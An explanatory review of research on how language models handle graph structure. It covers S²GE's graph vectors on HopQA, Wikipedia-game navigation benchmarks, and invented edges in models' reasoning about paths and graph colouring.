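A language model computes with vectors, each a list of a few thousand numbers. Normally it looks up the vector for each token in the prompt in a fixed table. But a separate program can also compute vectors from a graph and insert them in the prompt before the question.

*Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to give a language model a graph as vectors. A graph neural network starts with one vector per node and repeatedly updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours. After two rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within two hops of it. A small network, the projector, then converts these vectors to the size the language model uses. Training adjusts both networks to improve the language model's answers.

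Giving the model the graph as vectors avoids having to write the edges in an arbitrary order, and it can improve accuracy. On questions about the length of the shortest path, Google's PaLM 2 scored 63.8% with the vectors and 40.4% with the best of five text prompts. It scored 46.2% with a trained soft prompt, a set of vectors that is the same for every question and contains nothing about the graph. The researchers attributed that score to the model always giving the most common answer, a strategy that scores only 20% on HopQA.

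### The four graphs and the S²GE system

| Graph | What the nodes are | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | Papers, authors and venues | 11.5 million | 87.6 million |
| Biomedical | Diseases, symptoms, compounds, side effects and others | 47,031 | 3.4 million |
| GoodReads | Books, authors, publishers and series | 3.8 million | 11.7 million |
| PubMed | Papers that cite one another | 19,717 | 88,648 |

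The first three graphs come from a collection built in *Graph Chain-of-Thought* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) for questions such as who wrote a given paper. Guo and colleagues kept the graphs and wrote new questions about distance, including 2,000 training questions per graph.

The paper's own system, S²GE, combines Llama 3 8B with a graph network. It can't show the model 11 million nodes, so it first selects up to 32. It always includes the start and target if they are available, then adds nodes around them, preferring those with many edges. On 100 DBLP questions, selecting only by number of edges never captured the start and target. Expanding one hop from them captured a path between them in 58% of cases, and expanding two hops did so in 83.5%.

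S²GE then marks each node as the start, the target, a node near one of them, or background. It sorts the nodes by these roles, by their distances from the start and the target, and by their number of edges. It computes the distances with a breadth-first search inside the sample, so a program does some of the searching before the model starts. If the sample contains a shortest path, the distance this search finds between the start and the target is the answer.

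The last part is a term added to the training objective, which is

L = L_LM + 0.25 × L_align.

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. L_align measures how far the similarity between two nodes' vectors is from a target. The target is 0 if no edge joins the nodes and 1/√((a + 1)(b + 1)) if one does, where a and b are the numbers of edges each node has. Arden and Belmar, for example, are joined and have two edges each, so their target is 1/3. L_align is meant to keep connected nodes close together after the projector has converted their vectors.

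Guo and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on two of the graphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Version | PubMed | DBLP |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Without sampling around start and target | 25.0 | |
| Without roles | 47.0 | 32.0 |
| Without distance and edge-count cues | 45.9 | |
| Without edge-count cues | | 22.8 |
| Without the query syntax | | 24.1 |
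| With nodes in random order | | 33.8 |
| Without the alignment term | 52.0 | |

On PubMed, choosing the right 32 nodes mattered far more than anything else, and the alignment term made no difference. Removing both the distance cues and the edge counts lowered the score by only six points, so the model was probably not just copying a distance that the program had found.

The DBLP results are less reassuring because the largest loss came from hiding how many edges each node has. Well-connected nodes tend to be close to all the others, so a model can use the number of edges to estimate a distance without finding a route. This resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues suspected in NLGraph, where nodes that appeared often were more likely to be connected.

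### What happened when the graph was shuffled or removed

The main experiment compares three inputs. The readable version is the normal one. The shuffled version contains the same vectors in a scrambled order, and the third version has no graph. These are the percentages of correct answers, from one training run:

| Graph | Readable | Shuffled | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 34.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
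| Biomedical | 57.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| GoodReads | 76.6 | 34.2 | 9.8 |
| PubMed | 52.0 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

PubMed gives the clearest evidence that the model uses the graph, because the model scored at the guessing rate when the graph was removed. Shuffling the 32 vectors barely lowered the score, so the useful information must be in the vectors and not in their order. Shuffling is a milder change than it sounds, because each vector already contains information about its neighbours and no edges are rewired. A model that used only general information from the vectors would pass this test as easily as one that followed a path.

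On GoodReads, the model needed both the vectors and their order. Shuffling cost 42 points, and removing the graph cost 67.

DBLP is the exception, because the model scored lower with a shuffled graph than with no graph. Both scores are also below 20%, and bad luck can't explain that. Random guessing on 1,000 questions would score between 17.5% and 22.5% about 95% of the time. The model must often have given answers that weren't whole numbers from 1 to 5. A typical failure on DBLP was a string of six or more digits, mostly 8s. The low scores therefore partly reflect broken output as well as the loss of information.

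The ablation supports this reading. The DBLP version with nodes in random order scored 33.8%, while shuffling the normal version's vectors reduced its score to 6.0%. The first version had probably trained on random orders and the second had not. If so, the model doesn't need a particular order to estimate distances on DBLP, but it does much worse when the order differs from the one it learned.

Removing the vectors can have a similar effect. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied G-Retriever, an older system that gives a language model part of a graph as text, plus one vector computed from that part. Scores fell by 60 to 82 points when they replaced the vector with zeros, but by less than two points when they replaced it with the vector from another question. The model relied on having a familiar kind of vector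 in that position, but hardly used the information it contained about the graph.

A large drop in the no-graph condition is thus weak evidence by itself. On GoodReads, the guessing rate of 20% is a fairer baseline than the model's 9.8%, and the readable score is still 57 points above the guessing rate. HopQA would be a stronger test with a fourth condition that supplies vectors from another question's graph. This input would resemble the model's normal input but point to the wrong answer.

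### Why Biomedical scores are high without a graph

On the Biomedical graph, the model scored 57.1% without the graph and 57.8% with it, a difference of seven questions in 1,000. The 57.8% score is therefore not evidence of structural reasoning, even though it is nearly three times the guessing rate and the second highest of the four.

Guo and colleagues attribute the result to a strong task prior, meaning the model learned from its training questions which answers to expect. Balancing the answers doesn't prevent this, because pairs of nodes with different answers still differ in other ways. This graph has about 70 edges for every node, so most pairs are probably close together, and pairs four or five hops apart may often include an obscure item. Node types could be another clue. For instance, edges connect diseases to symptoms and compounds to side effects, so pairs of those types are more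 likely to be direct neighbours. A model could learn such patterns from 2,000 examples and apply them to the names in a question.

The researchers found no questions, pairs of nodes or paths shared between the GoodReads training and test sets. They did not check for single nodes that appear in both, so the system could learn that a node is usually far from others in the training questions and use that to guess distances in test questions. Training a version of the system without the graph, on the questions for each of the four graphs, would show how much of each score such guessing can explain.

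### Accuracy at each distance

If a model follows a path step by step, it should do worse on longer paths, because errors add up. S²GE's scores on GoodReads do not follow this pattern:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 60.8 | 87.7 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 |

The model did best on the most distant pairs and was wrong on 39% of the pairs connected by a single edge. Guo and colleagues use these scores to show that the model's success is not limited to direct neighbours. The scores do show this, but they also suggest that the model was not counting steps.

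The high score at five hops may be due to the size of the sample. A long path may not fit into 32 nodes, which would leave the start and target in separate clusters. Since no answer is larger than 5, a model that learned to output "5" whenever the two aren't connected would often be right.

Node types may explain why the scores alternate between high and low. Jin and colleagues list edges from books to their authors, publishers and series. In a graph with only such edges, two books are always an even number of hops apart, and a book and an author are always an odd number apart. A model using only this rule could guess between 2 and 4 for even distances and among 1, 3 and 5 for odd ones, and would score 40% overall. Even distances would be easier to guess because there are only two of them, and S²GE did well on both. The real graph has other kinds of edges too, so the rule may not be exact.

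The vectors contain information about which nodes are directly connected. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on vectors from DBLP to say whether two nodes are directly connected, and it classified 92.3% of pairs on GoodReads correctly. This test and the shortest-distance test use different pairs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, it seems that the language model received the information about direct connections but often failed to turn it into the answer "1".

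### How much better S²GE is than earlier systems

S²GE beats the best earlier system by an average of 53.5 points. The two earlier systems are *G-Retriever* (2024) and *LLaGA* (2024). LLaGA uses a template to arrange a node and its neighbours into a sequence of vectors. Most of the answers from these two systems failed because of their format, so the table gives their scores under both the strict and the lenient rule.

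| Graph | S²GE | G-Retriever, strict | G-Retriever, lenient | LLaGA, strict | LLaGA, lenient | Graph network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 36.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 0.0 | 45.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 27.8 |
| GoodReads | 76.6 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 6.8 | 16.8 | 42.5 |
| PubMed | 52.0 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 45.3 |

S²GE always gave a single whole number, so its score is the same under both rules. Under the strict rule, it leads the better of the two older systems by 34.2, 57.8, 69.8 and 52.0 points. Under the lenient rule, the leads are 13.3, 12.0, 35.3 and 31.7 points, and the average falls to about 23. So more than half of the average lead under the strict rule comes from how the older systems wrote their answers. G-Retriever tended to keep writing digits after a plausible first one, as in "555" or "4 54". LLaGA wrote explanations, or answered and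 then began writing a new user's turn.

LLaGA's trouble with form fits what others have found. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, tested its released weights, which had learned to sort nodes into categories. When they replaced the instruction with a sentence about ducks planning a concert, LLaGA still named a category about 97% of the time. This is a sign of rigid habits, not necessarily of an inability to use a graph. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, removed two of LLaGA's vectors at random, and its accuracy at sorting papers fell by 3 to 8 points, so at least some of the vectors mattered. (Removing the two most strongly activated ones, which were always padding, had almost no effect.)

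Guo and colleagues also ran a forced-choice version on DBLP, in which the program scores only the five allowed answers. This removes the problem of form entirely. The percentages of correct answers were:

| System | Readable | Shuffled | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²GE | 88.6 | 45.1 | 62.0 |
| LLaGA | 74.1 | 27.2 | 38.6 |
| G-Retriever | 46.7 | 15.4 | 21.3 |

LLaGA's score rose from 2.3% to 74.1%. Having the graph raised its score by 35.5 points, compared with 26.6 for S²GE and 25.4 for G-Retriever, so the older systems could use graph evidence, at least on DBLP. However, S²GE scored 62.0% without a graph, three times the guessing rate on a balanced test. Something besides the graph must be revealing answers here as well, so the absolute scores are not very reliable.

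The comparison with the graph network alone also avoids the problem of form, because that network picks one of the five answers and uses no language model. S²GE beat it by only 4.4 points on DBLP and 6.7 on PubMed. The lead was 34 points on GoodReads and 30 on Biomedical, where the language model could score nearly as well without the graph.

The two systems' successes were also largely unrelated. On the PubMed test, S²GE scored 52.0% and the graph network 47.5%. Both were right on 26.7% of the questions, close to the 24.7% expected if their successes were independent. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that S²GE makes a different part of the graph usable. Each system may instead have relied on its own rough cues, since two systems that both found the paths would tend to succeed on the same questions.

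Adding a graph network may not help much when the model also has the graph as text. In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, Petkar, K and colleagues (2025) found that models with a graph network did about as well as a soft prompt on questions about invented subway maps, including shortest paths, and that G-Retriever did worse. Di Francesco and colleagues found that a constant vector, which doesn't depend on the graph, matched or beat G-Retriever on all three benchmarks they used. S²GE gets its edges only through the vectors, so its PubMed result is better evidence that vectors can carry structure than scores from systems that also supply the graph as text.

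### Asking for the first step

S²GE also had to determine whether a path joins two papers in the PubMed graph and name the path's first hop. That hop had to be a real edge that leads closer to the target. The graph network was also tested on its own.

| System | Right about the path | Also gave a valid first hop |
|---|---|---|
| S²GE | 96.6 | 59.8 |
| Graph network alone | 48.4 | 40.4 |

S²GE was nearly always right about whether a path exists, but only 62% of its right answers included a valid first hop. The share was 83% for the graph network, which was right much less often.

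Even a test that requires a valid first hop is weak. A paper in PubMed has four or five links on average, so a model that picks one at random will sometimes move closer to the target. The model could also invent any of the later steps, because they aren't checked. The full-route questions in GraphArena and KG-LLM-Bench are stricter because they ask for every step.

### What a set of distances says about the edges

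HopQA contains only questions about distances. Guo and colleagues justify this by proving that distances determine a graph's whole structure. In a graph without weights or loops, two different nodes are joined by an edge exactly when their distance is 1, so a complete table of distances is enough to recover every edge.

This holds only for the complete table. The graph of invented countries has seven nodes and so 21 pairs. Suppose a model has missed fact 5, the diplomatic link between Eskova and Farrow, and otherwise computes distances perfectly. Following edges in either direction, it will be wrong about only three pairs:

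| Pair | True distance | Distance without fact 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eskova and Farrow | 1 | 2 |
| Belmar and Farrow | 2 | 3 |
| Delphine and Eskova | 2 | 3 |

The other 18 distances stay the same because another route is just as short. The model would score 86% on the full table. A tester who asked about five random pairs would have a 42% chance of missing the error.

HopQA's samples are proportionally far smaller than that. PubMed has about 194 million pairs of nodes, and the test covers 1,000 of them. Even a perfect score would leave nearly all the edges untested and would be compatible with many different graphs. The 1,000 questions can still show how often a model gets distances right, which is what the score measures.

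### Whether a larger model would do better

All of S²GE's results come from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model with eight billion parameters. Guo and colleagues did not test larger models, but they prove that no model of any size can be right about two questions that produce exactly the same input and have different answers. If 100 questions produced the same input and the most common answer was right for 40 of them, the best possible score on those questions would be 40%.

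The limit is correct, but it doesn't show how often different questions produce the same input, so it doesn't set a maximum score for HopQA. The sampling figures suggest there is room for improvement. On the 100 DBLP questions, expanding two hops from the start and target captured a path 83.5% of the time, while S²GE scored 36.5% on the test. If the test samples were equally good, the model made most of its errors after receiving the necessary nodes, and a stronger model might avoid some of them.

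## Finding a route through Wikipedia without a map

In the Wikipedia game, a player starts on one article, such as "Banana", and has to reach another, such as "Ferrari", using only the links on each page. Articles are nodes and links are edges, which are directed because an article can link to one that doesn't link back. The player gets much less help than S²GE, which received up to 32 nodes that a program had already selected and labelled with distances.

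Breadth-first search is impractical here because the player must move to a page to see its links, and moves are limited. They have to guess from titles and general knowledge which link leads towards the target. According to research reviewed in *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2025), people usually go first to a broad article with many links, then to pages closer and closer in meaning to the target.

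### LLM-WikiRace

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, built the game from a June 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They kept 549,232 pages, the largest group in which a player can get from any page to any other. At each move the model receives the title of the current page, the target, the pages visited so far and a numbered list of links, but not the text of the articles. It replies with the number of the link it chooses. The model loses if it hasn't reached the target after 30 moves.

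There are 200 easy games, 150 medium and 100 hard, grouped by the true distance from start to target. The table gives win rates for some of the models.

| Model | Easy (3–4 hops) | Medium (5–6) | Hard (7–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 91.0 | 54.7 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 87.5 | 45.3 | 7.0 |
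| Llama 3 70B (open) | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 80.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 64.5 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

With only 100 hard games, Gemini 3.1's true rate could be from about 21% to 39%, so the ranking at the top of that column is uncertain. The drop from easy to hard is far too large to be due to chance. The newest models tested were Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the results don't show how models released later in 2026 would perform.

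It is also unclear how well people would do on the hard games, because nobody tested people on them. Ziomek and colleagues compared the models with people on games from a public website, where players reached the target 98.5% of the time. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won all of these games with fewer wasted moves than the players, but the games were easier than those in the easy split.

Training helped mainly on short routes. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, by rewarding it each time it picked the link nearest the target. Its score rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games and from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones. It stayed at zero on hard games, even though the start and target pages in training were up to six links apart.

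### Whether a model knows which pages are linked

A model could lose because it doesn't know which pages link to which, or because it uses that knowledge badly. To separate the two, Ziomek and colleagues gave models 1,000 pairs of pages and asked whether the first page links to the second. In 200 pairs it did. In another 600, the second page was two, three or four hops away, and in the last 200, only the second page linked to the first.

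They scored the answers with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and R is the share of real links that it recognises. A model that always answers "yes" has a P of 0.2 and an R of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

Among ordinary models, F1 predicted the share of games won reasonably well. Most reasoning models won a larger share than their F1 predicted, by up to 20 percentage points. Ziomek and colleagues call this the planning gap and hypothesize that training in reasoning made the models better at planning. GPT-5 mini was an exception and did about as well as an ordinary model with the same knowledge.

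A difference in knowledge might still explain part of the gap. The game requires a model to think of pages that "Belgium" probably links to, which is harder than recognising a link between two named pages. Written reasoning can improve recall of facts, so a reasoning model may retrieve more useful links during a game than its answers to yes/no questions suggest.

One game shows how knowledge and planning combine. The target was Sječevac, a village in Croatia. Gemini 3 reached it from Vielsalm in five moves, through Belgium, Croatia, Zagreb and Samobor. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly placed the village in Serbia and spent most of the game among Serbian towns. It reached the page for Croatia but went straight back to Serbia. Even after more than ten moves without success, it didn't reconsider the village's location.

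### Loops and the failure to replan

Ziomek and colleagues count a game as containing a loop if the model visits any page more than once. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of hard games and won only 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't loop. These figures give a success rate of about 23%, which matches its score.

The paper gives two figures for how often Claude Opus 4.5 still won a hard game after looping, 1% in the main text and 12% in an appendix. The 12% figure must be closer, because Opus looped in 92% of hard games and won 18% of all hard games. If it had won only 1% of the games in which it looped, it could have won at most about 9% of hard games.

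In a game from Megalocaria to the Indian village of Rojhuwas, Gemini 3 reached the right district by move 7. It then spent nearly all its remaining moves switching between the pages for two neighbouring towns, Bawal and Rewari, each time reasoning that the next page should list the local villages. In most of the looped games that the researchers read closely, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was repeating itself. This sometimes helped. In an easier game, Gemini 3 chose Athens twice from the Parthenon page, then recognised the loop, tried Ephesus and won.

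Across models, the share of games won fell by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of games with loops. This is weaker evidence than it seems that loops cause losses, because lost games always run to 30 moves while won games stop at the target, which gives lost games more chances to include a repeat visit. A model may also loop because it has no idea where to go next. Forbidding repeat visits and checking whether the model wins more would test the effect of loops directly.

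### Forbidding repeat visits

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran this test on a much simpler player, a small program that converts each article title into a list of 384 numbers and always picks the link whose numbers are most similar to the target's. They call it an LLM, but it can't plan or write. It also has no information about which pages link to which.

They tried this and several other methods on ten games in a part of Wikipedia with about 100,000 pages, allowing up to 5,000 moves per game. In the table, a lost game counts as 5,000 moves.

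| Player | Games won (%) | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 100 | 12.4 |
| Human expert (a friend of the researchers) | 100 | 45.1 |
| Most similar title, no repeat visits | 100 | 155.3 |
| Random link | 90 | 958.2 |
| Most similar title | 30 | 3,502.1 |
| Best-connected page, no repeat visits | 20 | 4,055.6 |
| Best-connected page | 0 | 5,000.0 |

The "best-connected" player picks the page with the highest betweenness centrality, which is the share of all shortest paths that pass through a page. It failed because well-connected pages help a player get away from obscure pages but not find a particular one. Players that combined betweenness centrality with title similarity won 50% and 70% of their games, fewer than the player that used title similarity alone.

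For the similarity player, forbidding repeat visits raised the success rate from 30% to 100%. Without the rule, it lost seven games at 5,000 moves each, and the averages imply that its three wins took 21 moves in total, or seven on average.

Ten games is a small sample, though. A player that wins three games out of four on average would win all ten about 6% of the time, and the 5,000-move limit is generous enough for a random player to win nine. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) tested the same title program on the full English Wikipedia, with 6.9 million articles and a limit of 100 moves. The program won 35% of games when it compared titles and 47% when it could also compare the opening text of each linked article, although repeat visits were forbidden.

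Large language models were also banned from revisiting pages, and they still lost many games. GPT-4o won 71% of its games, DeepSeek-R1 70B 64% and GPT-4o mini 36%. Loops can't explain these losses. The models most often lost by running out of moves, so they were still wandering, but over new pages. Lifting the ban for half the games would show how much of the wandering in LLM-WikiRace comes from loops.

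Hickey and colleagues also compared how models and people waste moves. Suppose a player must make n useful moves and each move is useful with probability p. The chance of making exactly x wasted moves is then

Pr(x) = C(x + n − 1, x) (1 − p)ˣ pⁿ,

where C counts the possible orders. For every model they examined, the best-fitting n was about 1, even though real routes take several moves. It is as if the whole game depended on finding one crucial page. For people n was about 3, closer to the true length of the routes. Nine people played 109 games under a ten-minute limit, which cut off their longest games, but the difference remained when the researchers allowed for this. No model won significantly more often than people did, and people needed fewer moves.

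### What the numbered list hides

LLM-WikiRace is a poor test of whether models invent connections, because the model answers with a number from a list of real links. It can only choose a bad link or, at worst, give a number that isn't on the list.

The list also helps the model choose. If a page has more than 50 links, the program keeps the 50 nearest the target and shows them in random order. This affects about 29% of pages, but they include the broad articles that models head for. In the reasoning the researchers examined, Gemini 3 described heading for broad articles in 72% of games and Claude Opus 4.5 in 94%. On a page such as "France", which has hundreds of links, the cut removes many of the worst choices. The published scores don't include a player that picks at random, so they don't show how well one would do with this help alone.

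Ziomek and colleagues repeated the test with a different way of shortening the link lists, which keeps the single best link and fills the rest of the list at random. Most models scored about the same. GPT-5 mini went from 46% to 47% on medium games and from 11% to 7% on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on medium games and from about 10% to 3% on hard ones, so the original lists made the game much easier for at least one model. Llama 3 70B has identical scores under both methods on all three splits, which strongly suggests that it did not play the games again.

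Even the second cut always keeps a link on a shortest path. A fully random cut would sometimes remove it, and an uncut list would put it among hundreds of others, where models can miss it. In one of Hickey and colleagues' games, GPT-4o was trying to reach the page for the choir of St George's Chapel at Windsor Castle. One page it visited linked directly to the choir, but it chose the link to the chapel and reached the choir one move later.

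Their models were given up to 200 links, or 500 for OpenAI's models, and had to write out the title of the one they chose. If the title wasn't on the list, the program prompted the model again, up to four more times, before counting the game as lost. Llama 3 70B won 8% of these games, compared with 84.5% of the easy games in LLM-WikiRace. Slight differences between the model versions, the larger graph and the longer lists could all contribute, but a gap this big means that a score in the Wikipedia game depends almost as much on the rules as on the model.

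### Writing the whole route blind

The clearest evidence about invented links comes from a test in which models write page names. Margiotta, Croce and Basili (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia Graph Navigation*, collected about 4,000 games from a public website and chose 120, with 30 at each of four difficulty levels. The levels run from "medium", where 50–75% of people succeeded, to "impossible", where nobody did.

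Five models played every game in three ways. In the first, blind version, the model sees only the start and target pages and writes the whole route at once. The second version is the same, except that the model must explain each step first. In the third, the model sees all the links on the current page at each move and writes the name of the one it chooses.

The table combines the four levels. Invented links here are only those between two real pages. The figures are percentages of games.

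| Model | Won, blind | Won, links shown | Invented link, blind | Invented link, links shown | Invented page, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 90 | 78 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 54 | 79 | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 74 | 89 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7 | 22 | 93 | 69 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 9 | 89 | 84 | 26 |

GPT-4.1 lost 95 of the 120 games it played blind, without being shown the links, and 94 of the losing routes contained an invented link. With the links shown, it won 108. It won 80% of the hardest games with links shown, according to the table in Margiotta and colleagues' paper, although their text describes its performance on those games as perfect. Having the model explain each step first raised its blind wins only from 25 to 29.

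The small models are more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B had the full list of the current page's links in its prompt and still named a page that wasn't on it in 84% of games. Those pages were real articles, since none of the models invented a page when they could see the links. Choosing an unlinked page would be almost impossible in LLM-WikiRace.

Most of the invented links in the published examples connect related ideas. GPT-4.1 went from "Clock" to "Computer" to "Computing", but the article on clocks only mentions computers and doesn't link to them. GPT-4o mini went from "Silicon" to "Rock (geology)", a reasonable association, but the silicon article doesn't have that link. Margiotta and colleagues point out that some of these would be sensible links for Wikipedia to add. Because a Wikipedia link records an editor's decision, an invented one is a wrong claim about the page but not necessarily about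 the world, which makes it a milder error than inventing a border between two countries.

### Memorised links or a sense of what is related

GPT-4.1 won 56.67% of the medium games without seeing the links, while people, who could see them, won 56.66% on average. Margiotta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned a substantial part of Wikipedia's structure. People did better on the harder games, winning 34% to GPT-4.1's 20% at the next level and 15% to its 3% at the one after.

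The model's winning routes in the medium games were about three links long. If each link were an independent guess, the model would need to get about 83% of links right to win 57% of the time. It could do this by remembering links, or by knowing which articles are related closely enough to make a link likely. The researchers conclude that the model's knowledge of Wikipedia's structure is broad but patchy, and leave open whether it memorised the links or generalised.

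They also found that blind routes were shorter than people's, and suggested that invented links explain this. But they averaged only successful routes, which contain no invented links. More likely, the blind models succeeded mainly when a short route existed.

Hickey and colleagues provide some evidence against pure memorisation. They built the same game from citations between physics papers, whose links are much less likely to be in a model's memory, and GPT-4o won 64% of these games compared with 71% on Wikipedia. Llama 405B dropped from 47% to 32%. However, a program that picks the paper with the most similar abstract won 63% of the physics games, so a model can do well without a stored map or a plan. *Constrained Wikigame* tries to prevent models from winning easily by memory or similarity alone. It adds restrictions on the category of page, which the model has to check and justify at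 each step.

### Knowing links, planning and tracking a graph

The graph of invented countries shows why these games measure something different from a path question with the facts supplied. Given all eight facts, a model can get from Arden to Farrow by reading and searching, even though the names mean nothing. In the Wikipedia version, it would start with only Arden's links, Belmar and the Coast League. Neither name hints at Farrow, so the model would have to guess between them. If it had to write the whole route without seeing any links, it could only make one up. The Wikipedia game is playable because its names are meaningful, so its scores always mix knowledge of the world with skill at finding a route.

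The blind game requires a model to know which links exist, and GPT-4.1 knew too few to write most routes correctly. Planning matters when a model can see the links on a page but not where they eventually lead. GPT-4.1's rise from 21% in the blind game to 90% with visible links shows that it could usually choose well among real options, though this may require only a sense of which topic is closer to the target. Long routes to obscure pages require more planning, but they also depend on odd links that even a good planner couldn't foresee, so Gemini 3.1's 71% failure rate on hard games doesn't measure planning alone.

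When the whole graph is in the prompt, a model has to remember which nodes it has found and which it still has to explore, and it can abandon a bad branch without penalty. The Wikipedia game requires much less memory, because the prompt lists every page visited so far. Gemini 3 could see from that list that it had visited Bawal and Rewari many times, but it had no other idea about where to go. A breadth-first search always has somewhere to go next, because it keeps unexplored nodes in a queue.

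## Invented edges in the written reasoning of reasoning models

Asking GPT-4.1 to explain each step barely improved the routes it gave through Wikipedia without seeing the links. But when the graph is in the prompt, a model can use written steps to copy out a node's neighbours and record where it has been. Reasoning models, which developers train to write many such steps, do much better than ordinary models on small graphs. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave four models NLGraph's hardest questions about whether a path connects two nodes, and required the whole path. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%, while the ordinary models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% and 79%. R1 was built from V3, so comparing those two comes close to comparing one model with and without training in reasoning.

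These graphs have at least 26 nodes, but so many edges that two nodes are on average no more than about 1.8 hops apart. On graphs built to need deeper searches, the ordinary models' answers contained invented edges more than half the time in some conditions, and the reasoning models' answers did much less often. The rate mostly fell as the searches got deeper, but this isn't a sign of improvement, because the models had begun to answer that no path existed or to give incomplete paths, which left fewer edges to check.

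A route also uses only a few of the graph's edges, so a model can misread many of the others and still answer correctly. Colouring problems are more sensitive to such errors because every edge constrains the answer.

### How one invented edge makes a colouring impossible

Colouring a graph means giving each node a colour so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The model has to say whether a given number of colours is enough.

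One question from a 2025 experiment on reasoning models lists 21 edges among eight nodes, numbered 0 to 7, and allows four colours, with different colours for any two nodes joined by an edge. Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 7 are all joined to one another, so they need all four colours. Node 5 has edges to 1, 2 and 3 but not to 7, so it can share 7's colour, and the other three nodes can then be coloured too. If a model invents an edge between 5 and 7, five nodes all need different colours, and sound reasoning from there leads to the wrong answer, "impossible".

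Forgetting an edge has the opposite effect. If the list did include an edge between 5 and 7, the right answer would be "impossible", and a model that overlooked it could produce a colouring that breaks the rule. Forgetting an edge can never make a graph harder to colour, so a model that calls a colourable graph impossible has either invented an edge or made a mistake in its reasoning.

### GPT-4 as a checker of colourings

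An earlier experiment found many invented edges in a simpler task, checking a proposed graph colouring, which a program can do by looking at each edge once. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check 500 proposed colourings of small graphs. Some were correct, some gave both ends of one edge the same colour, some used too many colours, some were random, and some were GPT-4's own attempts.

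GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings, typically by claiming that an edge joined two nodes of the same colour when none did. Such claims appeared in 256 of the 500 answers. They were most common for the colourings that the researchers had made correct, appearing in 72 of 100 answers, compared with 26 of 100 for random colourings. In a random colouring, many edges join nodes of the same colour, so a model that names a same-coloured pair without checking for an edge will often be right by luck.

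GPT-4 sometimes gave a node the wrong colour too, but it never named a node that wasn't in the graph. This is consistent with a model that takes node names from the prompt but guesses at the connections. The graphs were small and their nodes were numbered from 0, which would also have made an invented name unlikely.

The prompt may have encouraged GPT-4 to invent edges. It told the model to confirm a correct colouring with a set phrase and otherwise to point out which same-coloured nodes shared an edge. If the model leaned towards rejecting a colouring, it had to name a pair even if it had not found one. It may have settled on the rejection first and then invented an edge to justify it.

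Written reasoning helped GPT-4 somewhat when it checked graph colourings. When Stechly and colleagues asked it to think step by step first, it rejected 71 of the 118 correct colourings, down from 113, but accepted 41 of the 382 wrong ones, up from 25. Overall accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.6%, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%.

The errors lowered GPT-4's accuracy when it had to check its own work. It coloured 16 of 100 graphs correctly when asked once. When it could criticise its answer and try again, up to 15 times, it finished with only 2 correct because it kept rejecting correct colourings. When a program checked the answers and GPT-4 received no feedback, 15 attempts gave 40 correct.

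### False "impossible" answers from reasoning models

The 2025 experiment tested six reasoning models: o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini. Each model saw every graph in two wordings, one that lists pairs of numbers and one that describes friends going to a party, where nobody wants to wear the same colour shirt as a friend.

On graphs of four nodes with two colours, the models made only 18 errors in 5,670 answers across both wordings. In ten they called an impossible graph possible, and in eight they gave a colouring that broke the rule. They never called a possible graph impossible, but on graphs of eight nodes with four colours this was by far the most common error.

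This error stayed the most common on graphs of 12 nodes with six colours, where the researchers tested o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at their highest reasoning settings. They made 500 graphs with 47 to 56 of the 66 possible edges. By chance, exactly half were colourable, so the imbalance in the errors wasn't caused by an uneven mix of graphs. Each model answered the question about every graph five times in each wording. Error rates were at most a few percent, but far higher than the same models' rates on eight-node graphs.

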